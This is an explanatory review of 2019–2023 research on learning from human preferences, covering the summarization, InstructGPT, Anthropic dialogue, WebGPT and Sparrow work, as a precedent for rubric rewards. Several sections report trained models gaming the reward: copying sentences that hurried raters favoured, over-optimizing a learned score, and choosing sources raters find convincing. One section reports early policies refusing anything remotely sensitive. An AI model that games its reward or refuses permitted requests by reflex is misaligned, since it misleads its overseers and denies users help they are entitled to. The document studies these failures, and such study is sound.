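# Learning from human preferences, 2019–2023, as a precedent for rubric rewards

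## What is preference-based reinforcement learning, and which tasks did it make trainable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher with the second. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a pretrained language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and within a few years it had become a standard stage in building chat assistants. It was useful for tasks like summarizing a post or answering an open question, where a reader can tell a good answer from a poor one but nobody can write down the correct answer in advance.

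### Imitation, reward and the need for a score

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. A pretrained model can continue almost any text fluently, but this is not enough to make it do what a user asks. Developers therefore usually add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same computation as pretraining but trains the model to imitate example answers written by people.

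The training objective in imitation learning does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out. It also pulls the model toward poor examples along with good ones, and good examples are expensive. For qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity, there is rarely one right answer to imitate, so people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

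Reinforcement learning trains a model with a numerical reward instead of an example answer. The model, called the policy, receives a prompt x and generates an output y, and a reward function returns a number r(x,y). The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable. On text, one round usually consists of one prompt, one complete output and one reward at the end.

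Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the policy generates. In supervised fine-tuning the example answer supplies the target, but most of the policy's outputs are sentences nobody has written before. Ziegler and colleagues used two million outputs in a training run. People cannot read and mark that many for each experiment, so before 2019 researchers usually took the score from a formula. They used BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation, rules of music theory for melodies and event detectors for stories.

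For summaries, the formula was ROUGE, which counts how many of the word sequences in a human-written reference summary also appear in the generated one. ROUGE is easy to compute, and its average over many documents ranks summarization systems reliably. But reinforcement learning uses the scores of single summaries, and ROUGE hardly separates good from bad summaries of the same document. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.30 between ROUGE scores and human ratings on 2,500 summaries of news articles. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), training on ROUGE raised ROUGE scores but lowered the readability ratings from human judges from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. One high-scoring summary included the sentences "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races."

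### Step one: collect comparisons

RLHF replaces the reward formula with a model of human judgement. The first step is to sample several outputs for each prompt and ask a rater which is best. Ziegler and colleagues found that people could not make fine numerical distinctions consistently when asked for absolute scores. Experiments on artificial tasks also suggested that comparisons provided almost as much information as scores.

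The number of outputs that raters compared at once varied between studies. Raters for Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options, while those for Stiennon and colleagues compared two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following model InstructGPT, had raters rank between four and nine. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a rater who ranks nine outputs supplies 36 comparisons after reading one prompt. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one pool and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. To avoid this, they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

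### Step two: fit a reward model

The second step is to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score. It starts as a language model. The developers remove the final layer, the one that ordinarily produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces one number, r(x,y). They then train it on the comparisons. For a prompt x where the rater preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), the loss is

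loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model of paired contests, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. The loss is small when the winner scores much higher than the loser and large when the order is reversed.

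Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.3 and summary B a score of 1.3. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. A gap of 0 corresponds to an even split, with a loss of 0.69 either way, and a gap of 2 corresponds to raters choosing A 88 percent of the time. If raters actually pick A in 73 of every 100 comparisons, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest average loss, because a wider gap raises the loss on the 27 comparisons B wins by more than it lowers the loss on the other 73. The sign of the gap therefore shows which summary raters are expected to prefer, and its size estimates how large the majority will be.

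Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested that estimate at Anthropic, whose papers call the reward model a preference model, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They grouped pairs of outputs by score gap and counted how often people had preferred the higher-scoring one. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very closely, while those also trained on harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The check covered outputs like those in the training data, and Bai and colleagues found that it could not show whether the estimate holds at much higher scores.

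The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change it, so the zero point is arbitrary and the developers have to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates an output above the average human-written summary.

### Step three: train the policy

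The third step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model in the place where ROUGE used to be. Most of the early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in any one update. The reward has a second term, however:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces output y for prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised fine-tuned model from which training began. The first term favors outputs that the reward model scores highly, and the second penalizes moving away from the starting model. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is 0 and there is no penalty. If the policy has made an output 22,000 times as likely as it was, the logarithm is 10, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is one point. The reward model must then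 score that output one point higher than an output whose probability is unchanged for the two to have the same total. The second term is usually called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over everything the policy produces, is the KL divergence, a standard measure (in units called nats) of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

The constant β sets how heavily the penalty for departing from the starting model counts against the reward. Ziegler and colleagues show that the policy maximizing this combined reward gives each output a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Suppose the starting model produces summaries A and B equally often, and A again scores one point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy produces A 2.7 times as often as B, a split of 73 to 27 that matches the raters' own. With β at 0.1, it produces A about 22,000 times as often,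 turning a mild majority preference into a near certainty. If the reward model was wrong about A, lowering β amplifies the effect of that error in the same way.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's outputs, which might otherwise collapse onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, because little evidence supports its scores for very different text. A policy that moves too far from that text can keep raising its score while its outputs get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

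In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the KL penalty had a third function. Raters judged only the style of a passage, and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore wrote natural-sounding text that was entirely sexually explicit, which raters had been told to mark lowest. Two years earlier, Paulus and colleagues had also needed something to keep text readable. When they mixed the imitation objective back into their ROUGE training, readability recovered to 7.04, slightly above where it had started.

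As the policy changes, its outputs become less like the ones that raters compared, so developers can collect comparisons on the new outputs, refit the reward model and train again. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week.

A reward model lets a small number of human comparisons guide training on many more outputs. Ziegler and colleagues got good results on their simplest tasks from 5,000 human comparisons, while training used two million outputs. The 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage had no human labels.

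### Trainable tasks and soft tasks

Those simplest tasks asked the model to continue an excerpt of fiction with text that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. Raters preferred the trained policy to the original model 88 percent of the time for sentiment and 86 percent for description. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy against an automatic sentiment score from a classifier they had fitted to Amazon product reviews. Both rewards targeted positive sentiment, but raters preferred the policy trained on human comparisons from the task itself 77 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the final judges came from the same pool as the raters who had supplied the training data. The result therefore shows that the policy fitted those raters' choices, but not whether the choices captured what the researchers cared about.

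These experiments give a working definition of a trainable task, which is one with a reward good enough that reinforcement learning on it improves real performance. A score alone is not enough. Summarization had one in 2017, but training on it produced summaries that people found harder to read. Trainability therefore depends on the reward as much as on the task, so a task can become trainable when somebody finds a better reward for it.

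In a soft task, people can judge the quality of a response but no automatic check can determine it. Summarizing, writing a story, giving advice and replying in a conversation are soft tasks, while solving an arithmetic problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests is not. Many real requests are mixed. A medical answer, for example, contains facts that somebody could look up, as well as choices about emphasis and tone that can't be checked this way.

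Soft tasks make up a large part of what people want from language models. When Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI, about 57 percent were open-ended generation or brainstorming. About 18 percent were classification or question answering, which public datasets favor because they are easy to score. The proportion of soft tasks seems to have held up. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 figure of 56.4 percent for open-ended generation.

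Between 2019 and 2023, the main soft tasks that RLHF made trainable were summarization, instruction following and dialogue. Bai and colleagues chose dialogue because they expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people's intuitions are complex, easy to elicit and hard to formalize. Stiennon and colleagues made the broader conjecture that the method could work for any task where humans can compare samples, including machine translation, speech synthesis and music. However, raters may be able to choose between two outputs without judging them on the quality that matters.

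### The second attempt

After 2023, much of the progress came instead from verifiable rewards, which are based on an automatic check of correctness, such as a known answer or a test suite. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe them as the method of choice for eliciting reasoning. They produced reasoning models, which are trained mostly on verifiable rewards to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Open-ended tasks have no such check, and Motwani and colleagues report that the gap between them and checkable tasks has widened as training on checkable tasks has grown.

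Rubric rewards are the current proposal for closing this gap. A grader is a language model that scores outputs during training (some papers say judge or verifier). A program computes a rubric reward from the grader's verdicts on a written list of weighted criteria, usually specific to the prompt. The word "rubric" comes from education, where a rubric turns a teacher's implicit sense of quality into explicit standards that another marker could apply (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each medical or scientific question its own list of 7 to 20 items, with labels from "essential" to "optional" and a further label for pitfalls, such as a requirement that the answer avoid misinformation.

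Gunjal and colleagues place rubrics between verifiable rewards and reward models trained on preferences. They describe a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, that the output match the known answer. On that view, rubrics extend a method that already works for mathematics and code. They also propose rubrics as a replacement for the preference-based models, which they say need many comparisons and tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting.

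In both RLHF and rubric-based training, the policy trains against a model's judgement, which stands in for a human's. Both also assume that judging an output is easier than producing one, and RLHF assumed this of people. Motwani and colleagues tested the assumption on small open-weight models from the Qwen3 family. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt and picked its own best. With the stronger model GPT-5.2 as referee, the pick beat a single unselected story more often than not, even when there were only two stories to choose from.

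Rubric rewards are a second attempt to bring soft tasks into reinforcement learning. The first, learning from human preferences, produced several years of measurements. Some of those results may not carry over, because a reasoning model that checks twenty written criteria works differently from a reward model that outputs one learned number. To apply the lessons of the first attempt to the second, we need to know how large its gains were, where they stopped, and whether they stopped for reasons that a written rubric removes.

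## How much did human feedback improve summarization?

OpenAI ran two large summarization experiments a year apart, using nearly the same training procedure. In 2019 the trained model won almost every comparison with human-written summaries, but the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. In 2020 the model won by a much smaller margin, and the researchers trusted the result.

### The 2019 experiment

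Ziegler and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They used 60,000 comparisons for summarization and 5,000 for the style tasks, where increasing the number to 20,000 had brought little improvement. On the style tasks, it made no difference whether raters judged only the original model's outputs or also judged new ones as the policy changed. But on Reddit posts, raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained with continuing feedback over those of the policy trained only on judgments of the original model's outputs 64 percent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 71 percent).

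The Reddit posts included short summaries by the people who posted them, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The second dataset paired CNN and Daily Mail articles with the websites' bullet-point highlights as reference summaries. For each pair of systems, three raters compared summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority choice won.

| Opponent of the model trained on 60,000 comparisons | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
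|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 80% | 74% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues' model beat human writers 96 times in 100 but lost to a program that copies the first three sentences of the text. They called the result "worrisome" and looked at what their model was writing.

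The fine-tuned model copied most of its summary sentences whole from the source, 71 percent of them on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because the models varied which sentences they copied. On Reddit posts, the model began its summary with the post's first three words 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". However, GPT-2 already skipped such openings before fine-tuning, so training with the reward model may have taught it only to copy.

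Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 of the supervised baseline's. The baseline often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and its copied summaries were accurate. Raters chose them, and reinforcement learning made them more frequent.

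That explains the win over the supervised baseline but not the win over the human references, which the researchers judged accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its human summary 97 percent of the time. OpenAI's 2019 announcement suggests that raters in a hurry could have followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it," because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick. The results for the variant in the fourth row of the table partly fit this explanation. The variant started from the supervised model and then received the same human feedback. It copied only 6 percent of its sentences on Reddit posts and had the best ROUGE scores of the trained models, yet raters chose the copying model over it four times out of five. They had some reason to, since only 11 of the variant's 30 checked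 summaries were accurate.

The researchers could have caught the shortcut by comparing the raters' choices with their own, but agreement was low in every pairing. Two people choosing at random among four summaries would agree 25 percent of the time. On Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed with each other 61 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues report in their main text that they agreed with the raters 46 percent of the time, but their appendix lists 46 percent as the agreement between raters and only 38 percent as the agreement between a researcher and a rater.

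Quality control was also difficult. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, mixed in test questions on which its trusted raters had already agreed. The summaries in those questions came from the original GPT-2, so they began to look different from the summaries being rated as the policy changed. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, and some of a careless rater's choices might already have gone into the reward model by the time the company identified that person. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments.

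### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, set out to fix the data. They sent raters large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches, instead of collecting comparisons live. OpenAI's September 2020 announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, mentions about 80 contractors. The company paid them by the hour regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed most of their reason to hurry.

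New raters first worked through a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed too often did not continue. Before reading the post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10 and 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a common pool so that the researchers could measure agreement throughout, and they discussed disagreements in a chat room, in office hours and sometimes on video calls. The instructions had also grown. A good summary now had to serve a reader who would never see the post, and capturing the post's essence mattered more than accuracy or brevity.

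On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with the 2019 ones because each choice was between two summaries, where guessing gives 50 percent. But in 2019 raters agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with each other, and that gap had closed.

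The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons, hardly more than in 2019, and each covered two summaries instead of four. The improvement that followed therefore did not come from more human judgement.

### The gains on Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often raters preferred each model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written, so 50 percent means parity. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback reached 61 percent, while a supervised model ten times its size reached 43 percent. Human feedback therefore made the summaries better than the dataset's examples in raters' judgment, which a tenfold increase in size had not done. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model reached about 70 percent.

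Part of the improvement came from longer summaries. Raters tended to prefer them, and the trained models came to write closer to the 48-token limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the winner of a comparison based on which systems wrote the summaries and the ratio of their lengths. They then set the lengths equal to estimate how often raters would prefer a system's summaries to its rival's at the same length. This lowered the 6.7B model's preference rate from 70 to about 65 percent. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

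Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities. They gave the 6.7B feedback model a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the human references and 20 percent for the supervised model. The largest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary included. The models had not gone back to copying. In the 6.7B feedback model's summaries, 46 percent of adjacent word pairs also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49 percent for the supervised model of the same size. At 1.3B, the feedback model copied slightly more than the supervised one, 53 percent against 49.

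### Transfer to news

The researchers then tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles. The models had seen news text in pretraining but had not been trained on human comparisons of news summaries. On the seven-point scale, the 6.7B feedback model averaged 5.25, and the supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts averaged 4.41. A 6.7B model fine-tuned on news summaries scored 5.4, and the human references scored 5.54. The feedback model came close to both with summaries averaging 175 characters, a little over half the length of the references, and OpenAI reports that it scored above them at equal length.

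The policy's performance on news is good evidence that it learned something about summaries in general from the raters' choices. A policy that had learned only what was specific to the Reddit posts, about two thirds of which were about relationships, should have done worse on news.

Human feedback did not make the model the best news summarizer available. T5, a Google model fine-tuned on the news dataset, scored 5.92, and the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23. Because copying had scored highest again, the researchers read a sample of 143 judgements to check whether the old shortcut explained the result. In 20 of them the rater had scored the copied sentences at least three points above the reference, and the researchers sided with the raters. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because they assumed the reader had seen the headline, and 10 contained information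 not in the article.

### How high a bar are human references?

Beating the reference summaries is weaker evidence of quality if the references are that poor. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found that raters scored the CNN and Daily Mail references below the output of most automatic systems. On a five-point scale for coherence, the references averaged 3.20 and the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 averaged 4.15. When Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers for new summaries, the same model was only on par with the writers. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2020 that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance" because better references were possible.

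The question is still open for much stronger models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), raters blindly ranked human references against summaries from five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. The human summary ranked higher in 66 to 90 percent of pairings. Human summaries scored better on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored better on coherence. The human lead was larger with newly written summaries, which no model could have seen in training. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overrated the models by asking for one overall preference, in which fluent prose can hide missing content.

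Stiennon and colleagues also trained on a single overall preference, but their separate ratings are evidence against this explanation for their own result, since coverage improved most. The gain over supervised training is well supported. "Better than people" meant better than the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts.

### The cost, and the missing comparison

Training the 6.7B model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, plus the researchers' own. Far less investment went into the supervised baseline, which learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes. A fair test would have paid the same raters to spend the same number of hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues did not run it because of the expense. Their experiment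 therefore shows that human feedback beats imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) objected that the final evaluation apparently used the same raters who supplied the training comparisons. The 2019 evaluation had the same problem. The problem matters less here because raters and researchers agreed on 73 percent of the final comparisons, as often as raters agreed with each other.

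Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) replicated the experiment in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using openly available models and the comparisons that OpenAI had released. They used a different judge, GPT-3.5, which chose their best 6.9B model's summaries over the human references nearly 80 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 had supplied none of the training comparisons, but it may well favor longer summaries, as the raters did.

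### What made the difference

The 2020 paper reused the reward model, KL penalty and PPO from the 2019 work. Its NeurIPS reviewers, whose comments appear in NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), described the algorithm as the 2019 approach with minor modifications, on a larger scale. One modification may have mattered more than they suggested. The 2020 models started from a supervised summarizer, whereas the main 2019 model started from pretrained GPT-2. The 2019 variant that also started from a supervised summarizer hardly copied from the source text.

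Larger models certainly helped. Huang and colleagues kept the comparisons fixed and varied only the model, and the win rate rose with size across 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. Two of their 1B training runs over-optimized, producing summaries that ran whole sentences together without spaces and beat the references less than 20 percent of the time. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, readers disagreed over whether the improvement came from larger models or better labels. Neither OpenAI experiment can separate the two effects exactly, because model size and label quality changed together.

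A larger model alone could hardly have rescued the 2019 experiment, though. The raters' preference for copied sentences was even stronger than the model's tendency to copy, and a larger model would have learned that preference more faithfully. The clearest sign that the judgements had changed comes from Reddit posts. In 2019, raters preferred a post's first three sentences to the human summary 97 percent of the time. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters scored such simple copying poorly on a filtered set of posts from the same collection.

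## Did the gains carry over to open instructions and dialogue?

The gains from summarization carried over, on most measures, to general assistants, which receive requests for stories, advice, translations and explanations of code. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind applied the procedure from the summarization work to these broader requests, and raters preferred each trained model to the one it started from. Projects differed a good deal in how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than from supervised fine-tuning or picking the best of many outputs.

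### From one task to a mix of tasks

OpenAI had few suitable prompts for training InstructGPT at first, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had contractors write both instructions and answers. OpenAI trained a first model on these demonstrations alone and let customers try it, and their requests became the main source of prompts for the later stages. The final supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, and most of these prompts still came from contractors. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming.

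About 40 contractors did the writing and ranking. Their prompts could touch on almost anything, including sensitive subjects, so OpenAI screened candidates on how well they spotted sensitive text, how often their rankings matched the researchers', and how well they answered sensitive requests. The contractors who passed agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed at about the same rate when comparing summaries, a much narrower task.

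Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 received a prompt with worked examples to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers competed to write that prompt, and the winner was the one with the best reward model scores.

The test prompts came from customers using an early InstructGPT, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The gains also didn't depend on the raters who supplied the training data, which had been a concern in both summarization experiments. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

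Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions, with about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. The FLAN and T0 models did slightly worse than the supervised model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Customers rarely asked for the easily scored tasks that fill public datasets, so the choice of training tasks mattered a great deal, even before reinforcement learning.

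InstructGPT was also more accurate than GPT-3 in some respects. On closed-domain tasks, where everything in the output should come from the prompt, it made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. These gains came even though raters had put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

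InstructGPT still made mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came from their instructions to raters to reward humility about what the model knew. Performance also dropped when a request combined several constraints, such as ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text. When the prompt asked for biased text, it followed that instruction too and was more toxic than GPT-3.

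### Dialogue with two goals

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic addressed harmful requests directly. They had raters hold open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn the rater wrote a message and chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. For the helpfulness data, raters asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

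The researchers let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose raters by reading samples of their writing instead of measuring agreement, expecting that people who wrote interesting messages would judge replies well. Raters agreed with researchers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent in the 2020 summarization project. Training still produced large gains, so the method can work despite considerable disagreement when there are many comparisons.

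Anthropic collected the data in three rounds. The first contained 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons of replies from a model trained without reinforcement learning. The second added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons of replies that an early reward model had picked from several candidates. The third added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons of replies from newly trained policies, which Anthropic retrained roughly weekly for about five weeks.

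To test whether fresh data helped beyond adding more data, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the first round, and the other used about 15,000 from each round. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The reward model therefore appears to have learned distinctions from comparisons of better replies that it could not learn from comparisons of weaker ones.

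Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted as training goals. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and the reverse was also true. This is probably because a reply that fully answers a dangerous request gets a high score from the helpfulness model and a low score from the harmlessness model. Training on both kinds of data solved much of the problem, especially in larger reward models. Giving harmlessness ten times its original weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and by 1.5 percent in the largest.

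The policies did worse. Early versions gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Refusing scores well on harmful requests and is easier to learn than being helpful. Because raters had always picked the more harmful reply, the data also contained few examples of a good answer late in a hostile conversation. The researchers wanted a model that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, but their comparisons mostly taught it what to avoid. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

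Anthropic also compared its final model with people. It hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, and raters preferred the model's last reply to the writer's about 57 percent of the time. They preferred a version trained only for helpfulness 51 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" not designed to expose weaknesses. They expected their models to fall well short of a skilled human assistant on real work. The comparison is evidence that the model could answer easy questions as appealingly as a professional writer, which is still much more than a model could do without such training.

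### Answers with sources

Anthropic's raters mostly did not check facts and often preferred replies with broken links. A rater who sees an unfamiliar claim has to look it up or guess. Two projects tried to make that check part of the answer.

The first, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then wrote an answer that cited its quotations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of answering questions with the browser, and the researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers.

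Before giving an overall verdict, raters assessed how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim and compared the answers on several qualities. They did no research of their own. They judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge backed a claim, which is easier to settle than whether the claim is true. Raters agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

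Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. The first comparison is more informative because the demonstrators had the same browser and similar instructions. Reddit answers are often brief or offhand, and their style made them recognizable even with WebGPT's citations removed.

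*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs its answers with quotations. It sent each question to Google Search and had the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model answer from the results. A constraint on the model's output ensured that every quotation matched the source word for word. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation alone was enough to support it, then chose between two answers. The reward model learned from 33,242 such pairs.

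GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported 80 percent of the time on factual questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset and 67 percent of the time on ELI5 questions. Those rates rose to 90 and 80 percent when the model declined the roughly 30 percent of questions whose answers had the lowest reward-model scores. In comparisons with human answers, it scored 49.5 percent on Natural Questions, close to parity, but 42.9 percent against the top Reddit answers on ELI5. Menick and colleagues kept only Reddit answers that cited a link, which made the comparison harder.

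Asking raters whether an answer was supported made their job easier, but a supported answer can still be false. GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, because a quotation can come from a document that is mistaken or describes a fictional world. WebGPT did improve, with 75 percent of its answers true and 54 percent both true and informative, but it once cited a source to confirm that thoughts alone can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing sources that raters will find convincing, even if other evidence contradicts them.

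### Separate written rules

The rules used to train Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue model, came closest to today's rubrics. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke good behavior down into 23 short written rules, such as bans on making threats and claiming to have feelings. In one task, a rater tried to make the model break a single rule during a conversation, then reported whether it had. In the other, raters chose the best of several replies, as in earlier work. Some of the replies showed evidence from a web search.

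The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of data. The preference model scored replies. The rule model took the dialogue and the text of one rule, and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. A single rule model covered every rule, and the researchers found that it needed little data. For reinforcement learning, they averaged the rule scores, put the average and the preference score on a common scale, and added the two, along with small automatic rewards for valid format and brevity. A rubric grader similarly checks an output against written criteria, but Sparrow's rules were the same for every conversation, and its rule model was trained on human judgments.

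Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time, much less often than with the baselines. When Sparrow gave evidence, its reply was plausible and supported by that evidence 78 percent of the time. Training on the preference score alone made raters like the replies much more, but the policy also broke the rules more often. Adding the rule score and hostile conversations to the training lowered violations the most, and raters still clearly preferred the policy to the original model.

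Training did not improve Sparrow on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several causes. They had collected less data on these rules to protect raters from distressing material, and web searches often turned up convincing support for a forbidden answer. Many of the raters who compared replies had also never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke the rules, in which case the preference reward would have worked against the rule reward.

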